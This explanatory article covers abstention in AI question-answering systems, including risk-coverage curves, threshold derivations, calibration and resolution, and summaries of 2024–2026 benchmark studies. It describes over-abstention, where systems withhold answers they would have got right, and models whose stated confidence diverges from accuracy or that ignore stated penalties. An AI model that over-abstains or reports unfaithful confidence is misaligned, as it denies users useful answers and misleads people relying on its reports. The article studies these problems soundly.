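# When AI question-answering systems decline to answer: abstention, calibrated uncertainty and informativeness

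## What it means for a question-answering system to abstain

A question-answering system abstains when it declines to give a substantive answer because it lacks the knowledge or evidence to answer reliably, usually by saying something like "I don't know" or "insufficient information". Most of these systems are now large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to generate text, and they can write a fluent reply to almost any question even when they lack the facts. Abstention is one way to avoid hallucinations, which are plausible falsehoods stated with confidence. However, a system that abstains too readily also withholds answers it would have got right, a fault called over-abstention. Engineers have worked on this trade-off since the 1950s, when they studied it in character-recognition machines.

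A birthday makes a convenient example. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, asked DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese language model, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai, and told it to give a date only if it knew. In three attempts the model gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January. All three dates are wrong; the birthday falls in autumn. A system could reply to that question in at least five ways:

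| Reply | Kind of reply | Abstention for lack of knowledge? |
|---|---|---|
| "15 June." | Confident answer | No |
| "I'm not certain, but I think it's 15 June." | Hedged answer | No |
| "Sometime in autumn." | Coarser answer | No |
| "I don't know." | Abstention | Yes |
| "I can't share personal details about individuals." | Refusal on policy grounds | No |

The hedged reply still names a date, which can be wrong. The grading rules for SimpleQA, a test of about 4,000 short factual questions, mark a hedged reply as correct if its answer is right and incorrect if its answer is wrong (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, 2024). A hedged reply counts as an abstention only when it doesn't commit to any answer. In *SimpleQA Verified* (2025), a revised version of the test, a reply that lists several candidates without choosing one is graded "not attempted".

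"Sometime in autumn" is harder to classify. It is true and rules out about three quarters of the year, so it is an answer, though a less specific one than the asker wanted. Grading methods treat such replies differently. The grading prompt in *Cortex* (2026), a paper on moving documents into a model's internal memory, puts "I don't know", outright refusals and answers too vague to make a factual claim under one label. The grader in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) separates coarser answers from non-answers and gives them 0.85 of a point when it finds no outside evidence either way. A published rate of "not attempted" replies can therefore include both non-answers and vague answers, and two such rates may not measure the same behaviour.

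Many researchers would also count policy refusals as abstention. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as any refusal to answer and sorts the grounds for it into the question, the model's knowledge, and human values such as safety and privacy. It also treats abstention as a matter of degree, from 0 for a full answer to 1 for full silence, with replies like "I can't answer, but I suppose..." in between. This broad definition suits people who design a whole assistant, but it causes trouble for the study of knowledge, because a system that refuses on policy grounds may know the answer, and more evidence would not change its reply. However, *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa, 2026) found that abstentions on all three grounds partly share an internal representation, so models do not separate them completely.

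### What "insufficient information" can mean

Even excluding policy refusals, "insufficient information" covers several different situations. Some questions have no single objective answer, such as "What do people who are born deaf hear when they think?" Others are ambiguous. Itai and colleagues give the example of asking when the film *Casino Royale* came out, which nobody can answer without knowing whether the asker means the 2006 film or an earlier one. A question can also rest on a false premise, such as who wrote a novel that does not exist.

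A question may also be sound but not answerable from the supplied documents. An assistant that must answer from a staff handbook has to decline a question about parental leave if the handbook never mentions it, even though the personnel department could answer quickly. Finally, the model may lack an answer that is well known to other people, such as the date of Kalai's birthday.

Each of these situations calls for a different next step, whether a clarifying question, a correction, another document or a search. They also differ in whether the problem lies in the question, as with ambiguity, which affects every reader, or in what a particular system knows at the time. It can be hard for a system to tell which is the case. Itai and colleagues use the question of who wrote *Starlight Reverie*, an invented novel, as an example of missing knowledge. Someone who knows that the novel is invented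 would see a false premise, but a model that has never come across the title can't distinguish the question from one about an obscure real book.

*Beyond "I Don't Know"* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests how well models make this distinction, using a benchmark called UA-Bench. It contains over 3,500 questions from six existing datasets. Some are hard but answerable, including olympiad mathematics problems and research questions that normally need a web search. The rest are defective, either because they lack an objective answer or because someone removed a condition needed to solve them. The models had no search or other tools. For each question, a model had to give an answer, declare "data uncertain" (the fault lies in the question), or declare "model uncertain" (the question is fine, but this model can't answer it). There is no fixed answer key for "model uncertain", because the label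 is correct for a given model when the question is answerable and that model fails to answer it correctly.

Each label gets an F1 score, which combines precision (how often the label was right when the model used it) with recall (how many of the questions that should have had the label received it). On the knowledge questions, Google's Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 out of 100 at spotting flawed questions and 29.0 at recognising when it lacked the knowledge to answer. Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, scored 69.8 and 4.0. Ren and colleagues conclude that models are reasonably good at spotting flawed questions and much worse at recognising gaps in their own knowledge.

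The second half of that conclusion is better supported than the first. The scoring gives equal weight to the set of defective questions and the set of failed ones, so a system that called every question defective would have a precision of one half, perfect recall and an F1 score of 66.7. A score of 69.8 is barely above that, and even the best score on the knowledge questions, GPT-4o's 78.2, is only modestly above it.

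A low score for self-knowledge is also ambiguous, because a model loses the same recall whether it wrongly attributes its failure to the question or gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Ren and colleagues read individual errors and found wrong attributions in both directions. One question asked what joke an editor had removed from Wikipedia's page on dragons on a certain leap day. It has a definite answer, but models that lacked it often called the question vague or unverifiable. Another question gave the ratio between two chocolate makers' output and asked for the total, without saying how much either of them made. Models introduced symbols for the missing quantities and then attributed the failure to their own inability to work them out.

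Being better at solving problems did not make models better at recognising their own limits. The largest Qwen3 model scored 84.8 for recognising its limits on mathematical questions, while its "thinking" version, which writes out a long chain of reasoning first, scored 0.0 despite getting slightly more answers right (80.0% against 78.9%). The thinking version also scored lower at the other four sizes of Qwen3 tested, though the drops were less extreme. On knowledge questions, however, three of the five thinking versions did better than their plain counterparts. Ren and colleagues suggest that heavy training on solvable problems makes a model tend to assume that a solution exists, and so to fault the question when it cannot find one. This is only a guess, though a plausible one for the mathematical results.

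The figures describe 18 models from 2024 and 2025, which newer systems have since replaced. The benchmark also leaves out mixed cases, in which a model knows too little to notice that the question is defective. On one of the six datasets, the two models tested abstained about as often when the prompt allowed only a plain "I don't know" as when it required a reason. Deciding whether to answer therefore seems largely separate from choosing a reason for not answering, and the theory of abstention has mostly concerned the first.

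### Predictor, confidence score and threshold

That theory began with character recognition. Chow (1957) treated the task as a statistical decision problem and assigned weights to errors, correct recognitions and rejections, the cases where the machine declines to name a character. Chow's later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), described the best rejection rule and showed how the probabilities of error and rejection depend on each other. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) presents a formulation in which the best classifier declines whenever the expected loss from answering exceeds a fixed penalty for rejecting. This "reject option" developed into what machine-learning researchers now call selective prediction.

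Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, give the modern form. A selective system has a predictor, which produces an answer; a confidence score, a number attached to that answer; and a threshold. If the score reaches the threshold the system gives its answer, and otherwise it replies "don't know". Two quantities describe the result:

- Coverage is the share of questions that the system answers.
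- Selective risk is the share of wrong answers among the questions that it chose to answer.

Let g be 1 if the system answers a question and 0 if it declines, and let e be 1 if its answer would be wrong and 0 if it would be right. Coverage is the average of g, and selective risk is the average of e × g divided by coverage.

Suppose a system has a candidate answer to each of ten questions. The table lists the questions by the system's confidence in its answers, highest first. In each row, the last two columns give the coverage and selective risk if the system answers that question and every question above it, and declines the rest.

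| Rank | Confidence | Candidate answer | Coverage | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 2 | 0.95 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 3 | 0.90 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 4 | 0.80 | right | 40% | 0% |
| 5 | 0.70 | wrong | 50% | 20% |
| 6 | 0.65 | right | 60% | 16.7% |
| 7 | 0.60 | right | 70% | 14.3% |
| 8 | 0.45 | wrong | 80% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.30 | wrong | 90% | 33.3% |
| 10 | 0.15 | wrong | 100% | 40% |

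Plotting the last column against the one before it gives the risk-coverage curve, which *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) credits to El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010). Each threshold corresponds to one point on the curve. Risk tends to rise with coverage, but not always steadily. The confident mistake at rank 5 raises the risk to 20%, and the two right answers after it bring the risk back down. A designer can set a maximum risk and find the greatest coverage within it, or set a minimum coverage and find the lowest risk. Here a risk limit of 15% allows seven answers.

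Real systems can have much flatter curves than this one. Geifman and El-Yaniv used a network that sorted small photographs into ten classes with about 93.5% accuracy. They chose the threshold on one set of labelled images and tested it on another. This let them guarantee, with 99.9% probability, an error rate of at most 1%, while the network still classified 78.6% of the test images.

The curve depends only on the order of the confidence scores. Halving all ten scores in the table and the threshold leaves the system answering the same questions. Geifman and El-Yaniv emphasize this because neural networks' confidence scores often rank answers well without being reliable as probabilities.

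Ordinary chatbots have no explicit threshold for abstaining, but Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) report in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that language models act as if they had one, at least on multiple-choice questions. They gave several models 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability each model assigned to its chosen option. Then they asked the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain. The earlier confidence predicted which questions each model would abstain on, with effects roughly ten times as large as those of rival explanations such as the topic of the question or how easily a search could find the answer. The fitted curve gives an implicit threshold, the confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer and to abstain.

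To test for causation, Kumaran and colleagues altered the internal activity of one model, Gemma 3 27B, during the task. Shifting the activity in the direction associated with high confidence made the model abstain less, and shifting it in the opposite direction made it abstain more. Another model, Llama 3.1 70B, abstained on only 4% of the questions, and they left it out of the analysis. The evidence therefore concerns models that abstain when given the option, and does not establish that every model will.

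### Where to set the threshold

The risk-coverage curve lists the available trades without choosing among them. To choose, one has to say how bad an error is. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −L, where L is the error penalty. He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, set out the derivation. If p is the probability that the system's answer is right, the expected score for answering is

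p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−L) = p(1 + L) − L.

An abstention scores 0 for certain. Answering therefore pays when p(1 + L) − L is greater than 0, that is, when

p > L/(1 + L).

The right-hand side is the confidence threshold, t. For an answer with a 0.6 probability of being right, L = 1 gives a threshold of 0.5 and an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2, so the system should answer. L = 3 gives a threshold of 0.75 and an expected score of 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so it should abstain. Only the penalty for a wrong answer differs between the two cases, so whether "I don't know" is the right response depends on that penalty as well as on the probability that the answer is right.

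Someone who wants answers only above a confidence t can use the same rule to set the penalty for a wrong answer at t/(1 − t), which is 1 at t = 0.5, 3 at t = 0.75 and 9 at t = 0.9. Kalai and colleagues propose stating both the threshold and the penalty in the question itself.

Chow's rule is the same rule, with losses measured from the 1 point that a right answer earns. On that scale, an abstention loses 1 point and an error loses 1 + L. Under Chow's rule, a system declines when the chance of error exceeds the ratio of these losses, 1/(1 + L), which is equivalent to declining when p falls below L/(1 + L).

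In the ten-question example, L = 1 puts the cut after the seventh question. The system gains 6 points and loses 1, for a score of 5, the highest that any cut in that ranking could give. With L = 3, the cut comes after the fourth question and the score is 4. If the system had answered all ten questions under the L = 3 penalty, it would have scored −6.

The threshold t is a minimum for each answer, and most answers that pass are well above it, so the accuracy of the answered questions should be higher than t. He and colleagues prove this under the assumption that p is the true probability of being right, and they note that a trained model's estimate of its own uncertainty may not match that probability. The assumption matters more here than it did for the curve. To draw the curve, a system only has to rank its answers, but to apply the rule it needs probabilities that match how often its answers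 are right, a property known as calibration. A system that reports 0.9 for answers that are right 60% of the time will answer under L = 3 when it should abstain, however well it ranks them. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off between errors and rejections when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and proposes using a separate threshold for each class of answer.

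### Which questions the system declines

A system can also reduce its errors by abstaining at random. If the system in the example tossed a coin before each of the ten questions and answered only on heads, it would give three right answers and two wrong ones on average. That would halve both its errors and its right answers, so its selective risk would stay at 40%. The cut after the seventh question instead withholds three answers, all of which would have been wrong.

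Abstention is selective to the extent that the system declines the questions it would have got wrong. With L = 1, it would have got most of the declined questions wrong, because it declines any question it has less than an even chance of answering correctly. Higher penalties can lead it to decline more questions it would have got right. With L = 3, for example, the example system also withholds its answers at ranks 5 to 7. Two of these are right, but withholding all three is the correct choice because giving them would gain two points and lose three. At any penalty, errors must be more common among the declined questions than among the answered ones.

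Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, use a scoring rule that makes the emptiness of random silence visible. They multiply the points above by 1 − t, so that a right answer earns 1 − t, a wrong one costs t, and an abstention still earns nothing. The average score per question is then

coverage × (1 − selective risk − t).

Abstaining at random lowers coverage but doesn't change the bracket. If the bracket is positive, the system loses part of its gain. If it is negative, the score rises towards zero, which can look like progress, although a system that never answered would score zero. With t = 0.75, the ten-question system's score rises from −0.15 to −0.075 when a coin toss decides whether it answers, even though it is no better at telling which of its answers are right.

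Better selection of which answers to release can improve the trade-off between coverage, the share of questions answered, and selective risk, the share of released answers that are wrong. Terven and colleagues tested two ways of selecting answers from the language model Qwen3-14B: the model's own adjusted confidence, and a separately trained selector that estimates whether an answer is right. On trivia questions, averaged over two thresholds, the selector raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered selective risk from 23.0% to 14.5%. Much of the extra coverage came from the stricter threshold, where selection by the model's own confidence had released only two answers out of 2,000. The looser threshold gives clearer evidence of better selection, because coverage stayed close to 40% while risk fell from 23.0% to 16.2%. On a second set of questions, the selector again beat the model's own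 confidence, but its average score was slightly below zero, so abstaining on every question would have scored better at the penalties used.

A plausible overall rate of declining does not show that a system declines the right questions. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) trained small models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or hand it to a stronger system. One model, trained on worked examples, chose to solve 82.4% of a set of mathematical problems, close to the 81.8% it was able to solve. But only 79.0% of its individual decisions were correct, compared with 81.8% if it had attempted every problem. A version trained by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each correct decision, decided correctly 87.8% of the time.

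## Abstaining compared with reporting calibrated confidence

Instead of abstaining, a system that is unsure of an answer can give it with a probability, as in "15 June, but there is only a 10% chance that this is right". Weather forecasters have issued such probabilities for decades, and much of the theory comes from meteorology. Abstaining and stating a probability both draw on the system's confidence in its answer, but they differ in what they require of that confidence and in how much information they give the asker.

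### Calibration and resolution

Dawid (1982), in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, defines calibration through a forecaster who gives a probability of rain every day. The forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days given a 30% probability, and the same agreement holds at every other stated probability. Similarly, when a well-calibrated question-answering system gives answers with 70% confidence, about 70% of them should be right.

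Dawid points out that calibration alone does not make forecasts good. Suppose it rains on 30% of days and a forecaster says "30%" every day. The forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but someone deciding whether to take an umbrella learns nothing beyond what the climate records show. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, describe an equivalent language model, which is right 60% of the time and attaches 60% confidence to every answer. Both the forecaster and the model lack resolution, the degree to which stated probabilities separate cases with different outcomes.

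The Brier score, which Brier proposed in 1950, depends on both properties. Let p be the stated probability that an answer is right, and let c be 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The score is the average of (p − c)², so 0 is perfect and lower is better. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, explains how Murphy split it into three parts in 1973. Group the answers by stated probability. For each group k, let w_k be its share of all answers, p_k the stated probability and a_k the fraction of its answers that are right. Let a be the accuracy over all answers. Then

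Brier score = Σ w_k (a_k − p_k)² − Σ w_k (a_k − a)² + a(1 − a).

The first sum is the calibration error, which is zero when every stated probability matches the observed frequency. The second sum, the resolution, is subtracted because higher resolution improves the score. The last term, the base-rate uncertainty, depends only on overall accuracy and equals the score a system would get by stating its overall accuracy as its confidence in every answer.

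To see how these parts can vary separately, suppose three systems give the same 100 answers, 60 of them right, and differ only in the confidence they state. Each system gets 45 of the 50 easy questions right and 15 of the 50 hard ones. The base-rate uncertainty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 for all three.

| Stated confidence | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score | Selective risk at 50% coverage |
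|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 40% (on average, choosing at random) |
| 90% on easy questions, 30% on hard ones | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 10% |
| 100% on easy questions, 80% on hard ones | 0.13 | 0.09 | 0.28 | 10% |

The system that always reports 60% confidence is calibrated but useless for abstention, because any threshold lets through either all of its answers or none. The overconfident system in the last row has the worst Brier score, yet it can abstain as well as the calibrated one above it because its scores rank the answers in the same order. With a threshold of 90%, it gives 45 right answers and 5 wrong ones. Good abstention therefore requires only that answers are ranked correctly, and calibration is neither sufficient nor necessary for that.

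The overconfident system fails when someone takes its stated confidence at face value, because it would answer all 100 questions at a threshold of 75%. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) concludes that such a model is not really abstaining below the stated threshold, however often it abstains.

This fault is fairly easy to repair. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert explain that statistical correction can fix calibration after the fact but cannot add resolution. If a designer finds that answers marked "80%" are right 30% of the time and answers marked "100%" are right 90% of the time, relabelling the scores to match turns the overconfident system into the calibrated one. Relabelling can't help the system that always states 60%, because it gives every answer the same score.

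Terven and colleagues recalibrated Qwen3-14B's confidence in this way. They had the model judge whether each of its own candidate answers was true, took the probability it gave to "True" as the raw confidence, and fitted a correction on 500 labelled questions. On trivia questions, the Brier score fell from 0.314 to 0.189. The correction did not change the ranking of answers, so AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, stayed at 0.779 (0.5 is random and 1 is perfect). At fixed thresholds, the correction cut coverage from 71.0% to 20.2% and raised the average score from −0.075, which is worse than never answering, to +0.024, which is slightly better. Improving the ranking required a separately trained selector, which reached an AUROC of 0.852.

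Published calibration figures can be misleading. The most common one, expected calibration error, groups answers by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) notes that a model can bring this error to zero by stating its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer, and therefore also reports AUROC.

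In practice, calibration can also improve while selection gets worse. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a prompt that asks for a confidence figure, states the points for right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, and adds principles such as truthfulness and humility. The comparison was with keeping the answers in which a model stated the most confidence, at the same coverage. For GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure facts, the prompt reduced the calibration error from 0.172 to 0.104, but the share of false answers among those released rose slightly, from 32.3% to 35.5%. On the two other models tested, the prompt improved selection.

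### One threshold or all of them

Abstention and stated probability have an exact mathematical connection. Terven and colleagues use a score of c − t if the system answers and 0 if it abstains, with c as before. At a single threshold t, the system's probability affects the score only through which side of t it falls on. With t = 0.75, a system gets the same score for an answer whether its probability is 0.76 or 0.99.

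Now average the score over all thresholds from 0 to 1, giving each equal weight. A system that answers whenever p exceeds t will answer at every threshold below p and abstain at every threshold above it. Its average score is

∫₀ᵖ (c − t) dt = cp − p²/2.

Since c is either 0 or 1, c² equals c, and the right-hand side can be rewritten as

c/2 − (c − p)²/2.

The squared term is the Brier score for that answer. The term c/2 depends on whether the answer is right but not on the probability the system states. So for any given answer, the stated probability that gives the best Brier score also gives the best average over all thresholds. Over many questions, the average equals half the difference between accuracy and the Brier score. Of the three imaginary systems, the one that always states 60% scores 0.18, the calibrated one 0.225 and the overconfident one 0.16.

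The average also rewards honesty. If the true chance of being right is q, the expected value is qp − p²/2, which is highest when p equals q. For an answer with a 60% chance of being right, stating 60% has an expected value of 0.18, while stating either 90% or 30% lowers it to 0.135. This makes the average a proper scoring rule, meaning a score whose expected value is highest when the forecaster reports the probability it believes.

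Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, derive this result to train language models with it. They also show that if most of the weight goes to thresholds near 0 and 1, the average becomes a logarithmic score, which penalizes a confident mistake much more heavily than the Brier score does. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, traces the general result, that proper scoring rules are mixtures of threshold scores, to Schervish (1989) and to Ehm and colleagues (2016). Choosing a scoring rule therefore means deciding how much weight to give each threshold. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) shows that other proper scores also split into the same kinds of terms as the Brier score, including calibration and resolution.

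An abstention shows only that the system's confidence didn't clear a threshold. If a system with a 75% threshold abstains, the asker learns that its confidence was no higher than 75%, but not the exact figure, and doesn't see the candidate answer. If the system instead gives the answer and reports 60% confidence, the asker can work out whether it would have abstained at 75% or any other threshold.

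### Who should set the threshold

The case for leaving the threshold to the asker rests on five premises:

1. How sure someone should be before acting on an answer depends on the harm of acting on a wrong one, compared with the benefit of acting on a right one.
2. That comparison comes out differently for different people who ask the same question.
3. Askers usually know their own stakes better than the system does.
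4. The system has a better estimate than the asker of the chance that its answer is right.
5. The system can pass that estimate on, and the asker can use it.

If all five hold, the system should give its answer with a probability and let the asker decide whether to act on it.

Premise 1 is the threshold rule, and premise 2 is hard to dispute. Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, separates a forecast's quality, or how well it matches what happens, from its value, or how much decision makers benefit from using it. Two people can gain very different amounts from the same forecast. In the survey *Verification of Precipitation Forecasts*, Brown quotes Murphy's judgement that ignoring uncertainty "generally results in the largest possible reduction in quality and value".

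An example from Zong and colleagues shows how the stakes can vary. Someone injured in an accident asks how long they have to file a claim for damages. Suppose the system's best answer is "one year" and it is 60% confident. One asker is seeing a lawyer next week and only wants a rough idea first, so a mistake would do little harm and 20% confidence is enough. Another plans to wait ten months without taking advice and could lose the claim if the answer is wrong, so they need 90%. The table gives the expected threshold score for each, which is 0.6 − t when the asker acts on the answer and 0 otherwise.

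| System's reply | Asker with a 20% threshold | Asker with a 90% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| "One year." | +0.4 | −0.3 |
| "I don't know." | 0 | 0 |
| "Probably one year, but I'm only 60% sure." | +0.4 | 0 |

A system that applies one threshold to both people has to give them the same reply. If the threshold is below 60%, the system gives the plain answer, which harms the cautious asker, and if it is higher, the system declines, which deprives the other asker of a useful answer. Only the reply that includes the probability gives each of them the best available result.

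Premise 3 is more doubtful. The injured person may not know that a late claim is worthless, so they may act on a 60% probability when they shouldn't. Sometimes a mistake also harms other people, as when a parent asks about a child's medicine. In such cases the system may assess the stakes more accurately than the asker. It can explain them along with the probability, though an asker who ignores the probability may well ignore the explanation too.

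An asker could also keep control by telling the system what threshold to use, as Kalai and colleagues propose, but the evidence that models would follow it is weak. Moon gave short factual questions to 12 versions of four small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and varied the threshold stated in the prompt. At a threshold of 75%, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the rate by only 0.8 percentage points, so the models responded much more to the wording than to the number.

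Moon also compared each model's decisions on the same question at different thresholds. If a system's confidence stays the same and it declines a question at one threshold, it should also decline at any higher one. Without the extra line, individual model versions broke this rule on up to 40% of questions. To test whether the models lacked a usable probability, Moon then told them the chance that a candidate answer was correct and asked them to give that answer or abstain. The average score was 0.037, on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly.

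Larger models have similar trouble. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, told ten models that a right answer earned 1 point and a wrong one lost between 0.1 and 100 points, depending on the test. Even at a penalty of 100, when answering is worthwhile only above 99% confidence, the models answered almost every question. Explicitly telling them to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. Wu and colleagues trained a model with a different threshold in each prompt, but its refusal rate remained insensitive to the threshold. They had better results when they trained the model to state a probability and used a separate rule to compare it with the threshold. For now, a stated probability gives an asker more control over the threshold than a request to abstain below a certain confidence level.

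### How good stated confidence is

Much of the case for stated probabilities depends on premise 4, and the first reply in favour of abstention is that models' stated confidence is often wrong. Measurements vary widely with the model and the questions. *ConfidenceBench* (Matthew ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) put 200 private multiple-choice questions to 15 models and asked for a probability with each answer. The questions covered spatial puzzles, precise arithmetic, the exact wording of well-known books, and facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a particular day. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both had a Brier score of 0.103. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the worst score, 0.367.

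Someone who knew nothing could choose one of the four options at random, state 25% confidence, and expect a score of 0.1875. Five of the 15 models did worse. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105, close to the best models.

The leading models look less impressive under Murphy's split. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right 82.7% of the time, so it could have scored 0.143 just by stating 82.7% confidence in every answer. Its actual score was 0.040 lower, which is better. The volunteer was right 70.5% of the time and could have scored 0.208 in the same way, but actually scored 0.103 lower. This margin equals resolution minus calibration error, so by this measure the volunteer's confidence carried more information about individual answers than the model's did. Much of the model's low Brier score came from its accuracy. One volunteer is weak evidence for comparing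 models with people, but accuracy can affect any ranking of models by Brier score alone in the same way.

Few of the models in this test erred in the same direction on every kind of question. One exception was Claude Opus 4.6, which was somewhat underconfident in all four categories. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on spatial and book questions, where it tended to state either about 25% or between 80% and 100%. On the unknowable questions, strong models often stated 25%, in effect expressing "I don't know" as a probability, but they were right more often than that, so their answers were still better than random guesses.

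On harder questions the figures are much worse. Wang and colleagues measured stated confidence on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions. They also recorded the average score, scaled for the size of the penalty, when the penalty for a wrong answer was 10 points or more. The last two columns below compare each model's own decisions to answer or abstain with those produced by applying the correct threshold to its stated confidence.

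| Model | Average stated confidence | Expected calibration error | Brier score | Score, own decisions | Score, threshold applied afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 88.8% | 0.499 | 0.485 | −0.517 | −0.169 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 (thinking) | 76.1% | 0.474 | 0.424 | −0.610 | −0.033 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67.0% | 0.580 | 0.516 | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| GPT-5 nano | 50.6% | 0.479 | 0.332 | −0.688 | −0.004 |
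| GPT-4.1 mini | 90.7% | 0.841 | 0.774 | −0.853 | −0.169 |

Stated confidence and accuracy differed by about 50 percentage points or more for every model in the table. Applying the threshold to the stated confidence afterwards improved every score, so the confidence figures had some use, although the models had not used them to decide when to abstain. However, every score stayed below zero, the score for never answering. GPT-5 nano came closest to zero mostly because its stated confidence was low, so the rule withheld most of its answers. An asker with a 90% threshold who trusted GPT-4.1 mini's figures would have acted on many wrong answers.

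These results justify distrust of unchecked confidence scores, but they support abstention less than they might seem to. A system that uses the same inflated confidence to decide when to abstain will release the same wrong answers, with no number for anyone to check. Abstention has an advantage only when the scores rank answers well but are poorly calibrated. A designer with labelled examples can then find a good threshold by trial, but could also use those examples to correct the probabilities.

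Both approaches do worse when the questions change. Terven and colleagues fitted their correction on trivia questions and applied it unchanged to a second set, where the average score was −0.031. Moon found that an external threshold on corrected confidence beat the models' own abstention at t = 0.5 when the correction came from the same set of questions. When the correction came from a different dataset than the test questions, the threshold did worse than the models' own abstention at t = 0.75. So a designer who does not know what people will ask cannot fully rely on either the probabilities or the threshold.

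Only a comparison with outcomes can show whether a forecaster is well calibrated; the forecaster's own opinion can't settle it. Dawid proves that a forecaster whose probabilities are consistent with one another, and who learns each day's outcome before the next forecast, must expect to be well calibrated, however bad the record so far.

### Wider knowledge and awareness of its limits

Yona and colleagues argue that models now make fewer factual errors mainly because they hold more facts, and much less because they have become better at telling what they know from what they don't. They suspect that the second ability is inherently hard to improve. If they are right, the problem may not go away soon.

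Their main evidence concerns how well a model's confidence ranks its right answers above its wrong ones, measured by AUROC. Across published studies of factual questions, they find values mostly between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulate a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 that gets 25% of its answers wrong. To cut its error rate to 5% by abstaining, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers. They call this loss a "utility tax". It is still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and falls below 5% only at 0.95 or higher, which no method they know of has reached on questions that depend on factual knowledge. They also plot recent models' results on SimpleQA Verified. Most of the models answer nearly everything and make many errors, the more reliable ones make fewer errors by answering fewer questions, and none combines high accuracy with few errors.

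This evidence is stronger for the claim that ranking is limited than for the claim about where past gains came from. The ranking figures come from different models and tasks, and the plot compares models with one another. Showing that awareness has lagged behind knowledge would require measuring both on the same questions across successive generations of models. The limits on ranking may also be less fixed than Yona and colleagues suppose. The selector that Terven and colleagues trained raised AUROC from 0.648 to 0.787 on the second set of questions, which it was not trained on. At that level, though, abstaining still means withholding many correct answers.

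Given these limits, Yona and colleagues want systems to express uncertainty rather than abstain. They propose to reserve the word "hallucination" for confident errors, so that a wrong answer with a suitable hedge would count as a hypothesis. They call for "faithful uncertainty", in which the doubt a model expresses matches the doubt in its internal state. If a model says it is unsure, it should be one that would probably give a conflicting answer if asked again. When a calibrated model has 60% confidence in each of a set of answers, abstaining on them avoids the 40% that are wrong but also withholds the 60% that are right. Hedging each answer accurately gives the user all of them, along with a warning of how uncertain they are.

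They think this goal is more achievable than eliminating errors, because a faithful model only has to match its own internal state, not the world. Some researchers reply that models represent the truth internally and that better probes will extract it. Yona and colleagues doubt that this holds for the enormous number of obscure facts, and point out that usable confidence signals already exist. But *MetaFaith* (Liu, Rudner and Cohan, 2025) tested many models, datasets and prompts, and found that models largely fail to match their hedges to their internal uncertainty.

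The askers in the legal example need calibration, which is different from faithfulness. Murphy called faithfulness "consistency", meaning agreement between what a forecaster thinks and says, and listed it separately from quality. A model that has learned a popular error may give the same wrong date every time. Stating that date with confidence would be faithful, but the cautious asker would still lose the claim. Yona and colleagues accept this and call such cases "honest mistakes", which only wider knowledge can fix. To apply a threshold, an asker therefore needs both a faithful report and a check of such reports against outcomes.

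### Ignored hedges and single decisions

Another reply concerns premise 5. People may misread or ignore a hedge, in which case giving a probability has the same effect as giving the plain answer. The harm depends on how much those people lose when the answer is wrong. Suppose there are equal numbers of the two kinds of asker in the legal example, and each gains 1 point from a right answer. Their thresholds then imply that the first kind loses 0.25 points from a wrong answer and the second, more cautious kind loses 9. If both act on the 60% answer, the first can expect to gain 0.6 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.5 points, and the second can expect to lose 3. If more than one in six of the cautious askers ignored the hedge, their losses would outweigh the other group's gains, and the system would do better to abstain for everyone.

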